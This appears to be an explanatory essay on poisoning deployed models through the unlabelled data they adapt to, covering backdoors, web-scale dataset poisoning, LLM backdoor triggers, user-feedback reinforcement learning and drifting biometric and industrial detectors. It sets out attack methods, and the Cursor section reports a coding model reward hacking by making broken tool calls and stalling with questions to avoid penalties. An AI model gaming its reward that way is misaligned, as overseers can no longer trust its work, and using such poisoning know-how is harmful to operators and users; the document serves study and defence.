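# Poisoning deployed models through the new, unlabelled data they adapt to

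## How a deployed model is adapted to new data

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning model whose outputs people or systems already rely on. Its inputs rarely stay like the data it learned from, so operators often keep changing it after release. Adaptation means any such change to the model's parameters or internal statistics in response to new data. It also lets outsiders influence the model, because some of the new data may come from someone who wants it to fail. Poisoning means altering or adding data that a model learns from so that the updated model misbehaves.

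A classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera can be less accurate in a country missing from its training data. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a collection of more than a million sign images. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, got 92.6% of ordinary test images right. When it was retrained without any Polish images, it got 84.6% of Polish signs right, and the same test with Slovenia gave 85.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences between the test sets. The Slovenian set covers 200 sign types and the German set only 43, and the network still scored 94.9% on German signs when Germany was left out of training. The gap also varies between models. CLIP, which had first learned from pairs of images and captions, scored 97.2% on the unseen Polish signs. Narrower training data makes the gap larger. In *Synset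 Signset Germany* (2025), a classifier trained only on a well-known German collection scored 99.9% on that collection and 77.1% on another.

This is called distribution shift, and data from a different distribution than the model's training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. For road signs, the shift has several causes. Countries draw the same sign differently, as *TSCLIP* (2024) shows with the no-overtaking signs of China and America. Fog shortens a camera's range and washes out contrast, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Low resolution is another cause. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 87.7% on signs that filled fewer than 30 by 30 pixels.

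### Prediction entropy

Cars in Poland record plenty of Polish signs. This is the incoming data: newly collected inputs, unlabelled on arrival, which outsiders can usually reach more easily than the original training set. Without labels nobody can compute the model's error on it, but the operator can compute how sure the model is. For each image x the classifier outputs a probability p for every sign type, and the entropy of the prediction is

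H(x) = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the sign types. Suppose there are three. With natural logarithms, a confident prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has entropy −(0.90 log 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.39. An unsure prediction of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. No label appears anywhere in the formula. The confident prediction scores 0.39 whether the 0.90 belongs to the correct sign or to a wrong one.

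Adaptation methods use entropy in two ways. Some use it to choose images for people to label, since paying someone to confirm a prediction that the model already gives 90% probability usually teaches it little. Others minimise it. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that entropy rose as images were damaged more severely. Reducing entropy may therefore reduce error, but it may also fail to, because a model can reach zero entropy by putting full probability on the same class for every input.

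The two uses differ on ambiguous images, which are good to send to a person but poor for a model to learn from unaided. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes several methods that update only on inputs whose prediction entropy is below a threshold.

### Four forms of adaptation

In active learning, people label only a small part of the incoming data. The model ranks the unlabelled images by an acquisition function, a score such as entropy. Annotators label the top-ranked images, the operator retrains the model on them, and the retrained model ranks the rest. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this loop by labelling 1% of the pool per round up to a total of 10%. The model's scores therefore determined which 90% of the images stayed unlabelled.

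Labelling may cost too much, and the team in Poland may not have the original training images, because of privacy or size. Source-free adaptation needs only the trained model and a collected set of unlabelled images. SHOT, proposed in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020), divides the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns those features into class probabilities. SHOT freezes the classifier and retrains the encoder until it produces features from the new images that the classifier can classify confidently. The training objective rewards low entropy in each prediction and variety in predictions across the whole set, to keep the network from assigning every image to one class.

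SHOT uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true, so they can be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of an image from the second of five classes, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Minimising entropy may push the first probability to 1, making the model confident in the wrong class. SHOT therefore computes an average feature vector for each class over the collected set and gives each image the pseudo-label of the class with the nearest average. These labels are more accurate, but each image also has some influence on the labels of the others.

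Test-time adaptation skips the collecting stage and updates the model on each batch of inputs as it answers them. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, works on the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Each layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own inputs over the current batch, instead of using the values from training, and outputs γ(x − μ)/σ + β. After the model has made its predictions, a single gradient step adjusts the scales γ and shifts β to lower the entropy of those predictions. This step needs no labels and changes less than 1% of the model's parameters. The new γ and β take effect from the next batch, but the means and deviations affect the current one, so one person's image can immediately alter the answer to another's.

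On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged images, Tent cut the error rate at the harshest setting from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the means and deviations alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain did not come from minimising entropy. Tent can also make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues moved a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

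Large language models can be adapted in a similar way, called test-time learning, using the prompts they receive. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, found that minimising entropy could make such models worse, and minimised perplexity instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Training on medical prompts to lower their perplexity makes the model more used to medical language, in the hope that its answers improve too. To a first approximation, a small step that makes the question more probable also makes the right answer more probable if the gradients for the two point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues checked this on 400 batches with one model, and it held for 98.75% of them. Only a small set of added parameters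 changes, and prompts with high perplexity get the most weight. Because the model is trained to predict the text of the prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the training target.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote to label reasoning questions. The model generates 64 answers to each question, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition without solutions to learn from, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the vote can go wrong: the model's most likely answer may be false, or a finite sample may return a different majority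 by chance. Adapting to one prompt at a time is fragile even when every user is honest. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) report in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* that a fixed learning rate can make the model overfit the prompt and write worse answers.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Evasion means altering an input so that an unchanged model gets it wrong, such as putting a sticker on a sign so that a car misreads it. In poisoning, the attacker's images change the model, which can then misread signs the attacker never touched. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, assigns poisoning to the training stage and evasion to deployment. Adaptation blurs that division because a model that updates on its own inputs is still training while in use.

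Some poisoning aims to reduce a model's accuracy in general, whereas a backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger is present. The trigger can be a small patch or a faint wave over an image. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built backdoors into a road-sign detector by adding triggers to training images of stop signs and changing the labels to speed limits. The model then read more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model, so ordinary validation would not have caught the backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input that carries the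 trigger.

Anyone who looked through that training set would have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has its correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added a faint sinusoidal wave to a fifth of the training images of one German sign, the 50 km/h limit, without changing the labels. The network learned to associate the wave with that sign. When they added a somewhat stronger wave to other signs, the network classified several kinds of them as the 50 km/h limit with high probability. The attack succeeds on an image x if f(x + v) = t, where f is the model, v the wave, t the target class, and x belongs to some other class. In active learning, an outsider with no influence over the annotators can use only clean-label attacks.

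Results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the current model, including its parameters, and Zhi and colleagues assume their attacker has this knowledge before every round of selection. A grey-box attacker knows only the starting version. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider this more realistic for test-time adaptation, because the starting model may be public while its weights keep changing on the provider's servers. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs. Papers define these terms differently, and some use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the model.

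Researchers usually report a poisoning rate, the share of the incoming data that the attacker controls. This rate depends on which data is counted. Barni and colleagues poisoned a fifth of one class, but because there were 16 classes of roughly equal size, that was little more than 1% of the whole training set. The other usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, that output is the target class. Su and colleagues instead count every error on other users' clean inputs as a success. Their count includes mistakes the model would have made anyway, so it needs to be compared with the error rate without an attack.

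### Corrupted images in place of real shift

Most of the experiments use the corrupted-image benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, rather than images from real deployments. To make ImageNet-C, they took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used algorithms to apply 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended both benchmarks only for testing and asked researchers not to train on them. Adaptation experiments have to depart from this because they study models that update on the shifted images.

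The substitution keeps the original photographs, so the objects, the classes and the proportions of each class stay the same. A new country has different sign designs and a different mix of signs, and synthetic fog reproduces neither difference. Tent's results give some reason to think this matters, because the method greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but reduced it when a model trained on handwritten digits was adapted to house numbers.

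When building their pool of OOD data, Zhi and colleagues also corrupt each test image repeatedly until the model misclassifies it, so the pool consists entirely of errors. By contrast, ResNet50 classified more than four in five of the unseen Polish signs correctly. Wrong predictions tend to have higher entropy, so an image that an attacker has tuned for high entropy probably competes with more high-entropy images for annotation in the simulated pool than it would among real signs.

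## Reaching the original training set compared with reaching new data

Zhi and colleagues argue that adaptation data is a better target for an attacker than the original training set, for three reasons. Poisoning the original set typically requires insider access to the operator's data pipeline. Outsiders can more easily reach newly arriving OOD data. Attacking a deployed model that works well also has more serious consequences than attacking a poorly trained one, whose predictions are already unreliable.

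They make the argument in one paragraph and cite no evidence about who can reach which data. Some evidence contradicts the premise about insiders for models trained on scraped web data, and suggests that the openness of new data varies greatly between operators. The premise about well-trained models is roughly right, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

A carmaker might photograph road signs from its own test cars, pay its own annotators and keep the images on its own servers. An outsider has no obvious way to add an image to that collection. If Zhi and colleagues mean this sort of training set, they are right about it.

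### Training sets built from the web

Many large image collections are lists of links. LAION-400M, an open collection, consists of about 400 million captions and the web addresses of the matching images, so whoever trains on it has to download the images from the original sites. Some of those sites no longer exist, and when a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address.

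Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer could not have changed the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether changing so small a share could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) in their own copy and trained a model of the same type as CLIP on it. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen image to the class the attacker wanted. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

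Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought several lapsed domains from each dataset they studied and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, and found none in LAION-400M. In a smaller collection one domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

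The $60 figure is now out of date. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded image with a cryptographic fingerprint of the original. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still lacked these fingerprints. A fingerprint also doesn't help if the content was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it.

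Language models have the same weakness, because much of their training text comes from pages that anyone can write. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and the text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes from the attacker. If the account is accurate, one person with no inside access poisoned a widely used model through its original training data.

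Poisoning the original training set takes little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With 250 documents, this backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

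A model that produces gibberish on command is of limited use to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because it is easy to measure during training. They got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Outsiders can certainly get text into these training sets, but it is less certain that the text still affects the finished product. The DeepSeek case is the main reason to think that it can.

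An attacker may not need to reach the training set. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. An operator who downloads a public model and adapts it relies on training that somebody else did.

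The premise about insiders therefore holds for training sets that an operator collects with its own equipment or buys from suppliers it has good reason to trust. It also holds for public datasets if the original content was clean and the operator can check its copy against reliable fingerprints. It fails for scraped web data and for any model built on one trained on such data. A carmaker that chose a CLIP-type model for its better accuracy on unseen Polish signs might be using one whose original training data outsiders could reach.

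### Attacking a model that already exists

Apart from differences in access, someone who poisons adaptation data can study the deployed model first, while someone who poisons web pages is trying to influence a model that nobody has trained yet. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning web pages "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

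Being able to study the model helps a lot with attacks that exploit how it scores its data, but only a little with attacks that just need it to associate a trigger with a response. Zhi and colleagues tune each poisoned image until the current model is unsure about it, so that the acquisition function will select it. When they tuned the images on a different model, the advantage over random selection disappeared. Such an attack would be hard to aim at an original training set, because the model does not exist yet and the attacker would have to tune the images on a substitute. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which only had to teach the model a trigger, needed no tuning on any model.

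Timing separates the two routes less than one might expect, because an attacker can also time the poisoning of an original training set. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month, and developers train language models on these copies because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict, to the minute, when the copying process would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the copy permanently, even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later.

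The larger difference comes afterwards. A poisoned Wikipedia article may have to wait months before a developer trains on it and releases the model, and the attacker may never learn whether it played any part. A model that adapts every few hours gives an answer much sooner. The attacker can submit some data, query the updated model, change the data and try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

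1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, an attacker has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty updates. Real attempts would not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the formula predicts, but an operator who notices strange submissions can block the account. Later updates on clean data may also gradually reduce the poison's effect, as further training did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

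Poison in the original training set works only if its effect survives everything the developer later does to the model. Adaptation data changes a model that is already in use, so poison in it may affect the model's next answers with no further training in between.

Attacking a well-trained model that people rely on makes sense, but this alone does not favour poisoning adaptation data, because poison in the original training set can also end up in a deployed model. An attacker who poisons adaptation data knows which model is in use and who depends on it. Poisoning a public dataset can affect more models, since a single purchase of lapsed domains could affect everyone who later downloads the images. Adaptation data would therefore probably suit somebody who wants to mislead one carmaker's cars better than somebody who wants to damage as many models as possible.

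The premise is a deployed model that works well, but the operator is adapting it because it does worse on the new distribution than on its original one. An attack that merely lowers accuracy on Polish signs therefore has less accuracy to destroy. This matters less for a backdoor, which may also work on the signs that the model already reads correctly.

### Fifty poisoned examples in a small set

Adaptation sets are usually much smaller than original training sets, which seems to help the attacker. The lower of the two poisoning rates that Zhi and colleagues tested was 0.5%. An attacker would need 50 poisoned images to reach that rate in a set of 10,000, but 50,000 in a set of 10 million.

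Active learning can increase the share further. If annotators label only 1,000 of the 10,000 images and the acquisition function selects all fifty poisoned ones, the attacker controls 5% of the data the model learns from. Test-time adaptation uses even smaller sets, so one poisoned image in a batch of 200 makes up 0.5% of the batch.

This argument assumes that the share of poisoned data determines whether an attack succeeds, but results from Souly and colleagues are evidence against that. Besides training models from scratch, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

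If road-sign classifiers behave the same way, fifty poisoned images would work about as well among 10 million as among 10,000. The small set would then give the attacker no advantage, and could be harder to poison unnoticed. If an attack needed 250 examples, they would make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000 but 0.0025% of a set of 10 million. At five seconds an image, one person could check the small set in about 14 hours, while the large one would take roughly seven years of full-time work. Checking every image would expose cruder attacks, but would not reliably expose a faint trigger on a correctly labelled sign.

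The result may not carry over to images. Souly and colleagues studied backdoors in language models, and their poisoned examples paired the trigger directly with the behaviour they wanted. A model would learn the association less directly from a clean-label image, because the label would be correct even without the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data by a factor of a hundred, whereas the comparison between 10,000 and 10 million spans a factor of a thousand. The arrangement of the poisoned examples mattered as well as their number, since the attack needed more of them when many were packed into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, but they did not establish this.

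The experiments by Zhi and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the pool. They doubled the number while keeping the pool the same size, which also doubled the share. A useful test would keep the number of poisoned images at fifty and vary the number of clean ones.

For some adaptation methods, though, the share matters as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a method uses the mean of n inputs, and an attacker replaces one input x with x′. The mean moves by

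(x′ − x)/n.

The same replacement therefore moves the mean of 200 inputs 50,000 times as far as it moves the mean of 10 million. Tent's normalisation and SHOT's pseudo-labels both depend on such means, although SHOT weights each image by the model's predictions, which complicates the formula without changing the point. So the argument from small sets is sound for attacks that shift an average, but doubtful for backdoors that a model learns through many training steps.

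### New data that outsiders cannot easily change

Zhi and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and autonomous systems as fields where models learn from new data. In both, the new data often comes from the operator's own equipment. A hospital's scans come from its own machines, and staff usually file them under a patient's record through accounts the hospital controls. A carmaker's pictures come from cameras it built into its cars.

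An outsider can still change what a camera records, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign that passing cars will photograph. But the attacker cannot choose the distance, angle or light, and cannot add a faint wave pattern to the image file. This kind of access becomes less useful the more exactly a poisoned image has to match the attacker's design.

Other new data arrives through user accounts, and here an outsider does control the file. The operator can limit how much each account contributes, hold submissions for review or accept data only from known partners. An attacker can still get poisoned data through by opening several accounts or taking over an honest user's. With these measures, sources of new data range from an open upload form to a locked hospital archive, and the premise is plainly true only of the upload form.

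The attack by Zhi and colleagues requires more access than an upload form provides. Their attacker needs white-box knowledge and the ability to alter some of the incoming images before they enter the pool. The attacker must also be able to see the other images in the unlabelled pool, because the procedure begins by ranking the pool by entropy. Together, these abilities amount to something close to the insider access that Zhi and colleagues consider rare for the original training set, and somebody who uploads photographs from a phone has none of them. A fair comparison would consider the same attacker for both sets. An uploader can reach the new data but would have to mount a weaker attack than the one Zhi and colleagues describe, and an employee might be able to reach both sets.

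Banerjee and Aarne nearly reverse the argument for the companies that build the largest language models. Outsiders can poison the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage, by publishing it on the web. Most of the data for later stages comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires an insider. They add that companies probably vet this later data less strictly, because they expect attacks through the public web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Souly and colleagues point out, however, that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they note that the practical feasibility of this has been studied less.

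Banerjee and Aarne make one exception, for models that keep learning from their users. People could prompt such a model for undesirable answers, rate them highly and gradually shift its behaviour without breaking into any system. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) classes this as "live" poisoning, as opposed to poisoning before deployment, and gives the example of a travel assistant that learns from feedback which flight providers its users prefer. Among language models, the premise that new data is accessible is strongest for those that learn from their users in this way.

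### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published accounts of two such systems, both trained on its customers' behaviour. The older one suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took between one and a half and two hours.

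They explain the training with a simplified reward. The model receives 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and nothing when it makes no suggestion. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The reward that Cursor actually used is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.

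The simple version gives some idea of what dishonest users could do. Suppose honest programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion only 10% of the time, so the model should learn not to show it. If attackers accept it every time, they need to supply one in six of the responses to that kind of suggestion to raise acceptance to the 25% threshold, because 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.10 = 0.25. The attackers' share matters here too, because honest rejections offset dishonest acceptances. They need one in six only of the responses to similar suggestions, which may be far fewer than the 400 million daily requests. One in six of all requests would be far more than a small group could supply.

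Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then evaluates the new version and deploys it if quality has not dropped significantly. In a comparison on live users, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

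The account describes the system before SpaceX bought the company, a purchase completed in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026). *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the tool's new name.

Composer's training data is partly labelled, because a user's response to an edit serves as a reward that makes similar edits more or less likely. In active learning, trusted annotators supply the labels, whereas a Composer user provides both the task and the judgement of how well the model did it. In that respect, an attacker would be in a stronger position than the one Zhi and colleagues assume, although a user's influence on any single update is tiny.

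Cursor's evaluation check can stop a bad version before it reaches users. It should catch poisoning that makes the model generally worse at coding, but probably not a backdoor.

Composer has learned behaviours that its developers did not want, without any reported attack. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code that it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that they caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward to correct it. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers intended. They show that flaws in how a company turns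 user behaviour into rewards can alter a model in live use, but not that outsiders could have caused the same changes.

Neither of Cursor's accounts mentions an attempt by users to poison the training, and there appears to be no public report of a successful attack on a system of this kind. The closest historical case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Tay as an example of data poisoning, reporting that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with hostile users had led it to post inflammatory and offensive tweets. The example is uncertain, since a chatbot can repeat offensive text from a conversation without any change to its parameters.

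The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal from Composer's users is noisy even without an attacker, and that it takes large batches to see progress. A small group of dishonest users could be hard to notice in such noisy data, whether or not they had any effect. Companies also have little reason to publish failed attempts. By contrast, if Pliny's account is right, the DeepSeek case is a real attack on the original training data, which Zhi and colleagues considered the harder target.

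## Why poisoned inputs are hard to tell from a real change in the data

Ordinary data cleaning removes unusual examples because in a fixed dataset they are often mistakes. An operator who adapts a model cannot rely on this method, since the model needs to learn from unusual examples. A filter strict enough to stop poison will also block much of the adaptation, and a looser one will let poison in.

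Suppose a carmaker measures how far each new image is from the training data, for instance by the distance between its features and the nearest class average, and discards every image beyond a threshold. In this invented example, the average distance is 2 for signs like those in the training data, 5 for unpoisoned Polish images and 6 for poisoned ones. Distances within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With 9,950 unpoisoned Polish images and 50 poisoned ones, the results are as follows.

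| Threshold | Honest images discarded | Poisoned images admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | about 7,220 | 3 |
| 5.5 | about 3,070 | 15 |
| 6.6 | about 545 | 36 |

The strictest threshold discards nearly three-quarters of the clean Polish images and still admits three poisoned ones. The middle threshold discards almost 90 clean images for every poisoned image it catches. The example is also an easy case for the filter, because its poisoned images have larger distances than the clean ones. If an attacker added a faint wave to an ordinary German sign, the result might have a distance of only 2 or 3, and all three thresholds would admit it.

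*DRMD* (2025), a study of malware detection, points out that the same measure of uncertainty can serve either to quarantine a file or to select it for labelling and retraining. Filtering on prediction entropy in test-time adaptation involves a similar trade-off.

### Valid and adversarial drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of a data stream. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes valid drift, which comes from a real change in the source of the data, from adversarial drift, which an attacker creates by injecting false data. Standard drift detectors signal a drift when recent data, or the model's recent errors, differ enough from earlier ones, whatever caused the difference.

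Adversarial drift can make a system retrain on poison when the real data hasn't changed. During a real change, contradictory examples can slow or cancel the adaptation. If people label only part of the data, fake examples that look new can also use up the labelling budget, even if the annotators recognise every fake. In the main tests in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), analysts labelled 200 new apps a month, chosen because the model was unsure about them. If 100 of those were fakes, half the month's labels would be wasted, leaving fewer for real new malware.

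Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that timing and quantity may help to separate valid drift from poisoning. Examples of valid drift should become more common as the stream goes on, whereas attacks may come and go and usually make up a small share of the data. These signs are less useful at the start of a valid drift, when the new examples are also rare, and a patient attacker could imitate a gradual increase.

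An attacker can poison single instances or whole concepts. Single poisoned instances are separate corrupted examples, and an outlier filter may catch them if there are few. A poisoned concept is a coherent group of examples that resembles a new kind of data, so a filter for isolated outliers will miss it.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared instance attacks with concept attacks on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples, pairing five standard drift detectors with the same type of decision tree. The instance attacks gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. The concept attacks inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 examples. At the higher instance rates, accuracy on many streams approached random guessing. With enough false concepts, it fell below random guessing for all five detectors. The concept attacks did more damage with fewer examples,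 since even a hundred groups contain 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest streams.

The instance attacks are weaker evidence about a skilled attacker because they use random wrong labels. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish noise from adversarial data, which is deliberately designed to do damage, and random wrong labels are much closer to noise. An attacker limited to clean-label poisoning also could not produce wrong labels.

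Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, use "adversarial drift" in another sense, for the change that occurs when attackers alter their inputs to evade a deployed classifier. In this case, the operator wants the model to learn from the attackers' data because it shows what they are now doing. In the worst case they describe, attackers imitate legitimate examples so closely that the two classes overlap, and retraining on the same features can no longer separate them.

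### Filters that move with the model

A system can filter new data by comparing it with data it recently accepted rather than with a fixed training set. Each accepted example then shifts the filter, so an attacker can move it gradually using inputs that each look like ordinary variation.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied this problem in face recognition. A phone stores a template, a set of features from images of its owner, and unlocks for any face close enough to it. Some systems, including Apple's Face ID, then add the new image to the template to keep up with beards, ageing and changes of light. An attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern that makes the neural network place their face nearer to the owner's. The phone accepts the face and adds it to the template. The attacker repeats this with new glasses, each time moving the template closer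 to their own face, until the phone unlocks for them without glasses. The phone still unlocks for the owner, who therefore has little reason to suspect anything.

The attacker needs one photograph of the owner and access to the phone's camera, but doesn't need access to the stored template. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the recognition network and the acceptance threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three networks, with ten images in each template, and digitally added the glasses to photographs. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the images of the attacker without glasses.

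The number of injections needed depended on how the system compared faces. When it used an equally weighted average of the images in the template, one injection succeeded for 1–4% of pairs, three for 9–20% and ten for 77–97%, depending on the network. When it used the closest image in the template, one injection succeeded for 38–61% of pairs and three for 93–98%. Attackers who had to design the glasses on a different network succeeded in around 15% of cases after ten injections.

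Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose the phone accepts any face within a distance τ of the average of n images, and the attacker always places the next image at the very edge, in the same direction. After k injections the average has moved by

τ(1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+k)).

For n = 10, this is 0.09τ after one injection, 0.25τ after three and 0.67τ after ten. But if the phone compares a face with the closest single image, one accepted image at the edge extends the accepted region by τ, however many other images the template contains.

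In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested a detector that filters the data it retrains on. The detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings from an industrial plant. It raises an alarm when its reproduction differs from the actual readings by more than a threshold throughout a short window. It periodically retrains on new readings, but only those that raised no alarm.

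The attacker controls one sensor and eventually wants it to report a false value, such as a low water level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. A sudden jump to that value would raise an alarm, so Kravchik and colleagues changed the readings in steps small enough to go undetected and let the detector learn each step as normal. They assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule, and they justify this by noting that states sponsor many attacks on industrial plants.

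They simulated seven attacks with data from a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. The simpler of their two methods succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting. When the detector modelled two consecutive readings at a time, between 1 and 11 poisoned samples were enough. When it modelled thirty, six of the attacks needed between 5 and 39 samples and the seventh failed.

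These counts make the attacks look quicker than they are, because each sample is a long stretch of sensor data. In many of the tests on artificial signals, the attacker had to supply several times as much data as the original training set contained. An operator might notice something in that time, or normal changes in the plant might undo the effect of the poison.

### Malware in the training data

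Files written by attackers are a normal part of the data that malware classifiers receive, and these classifiers need frequent updates. Chen and colleagues trained one on a year of Android apps and found that its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that malware developers often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them.

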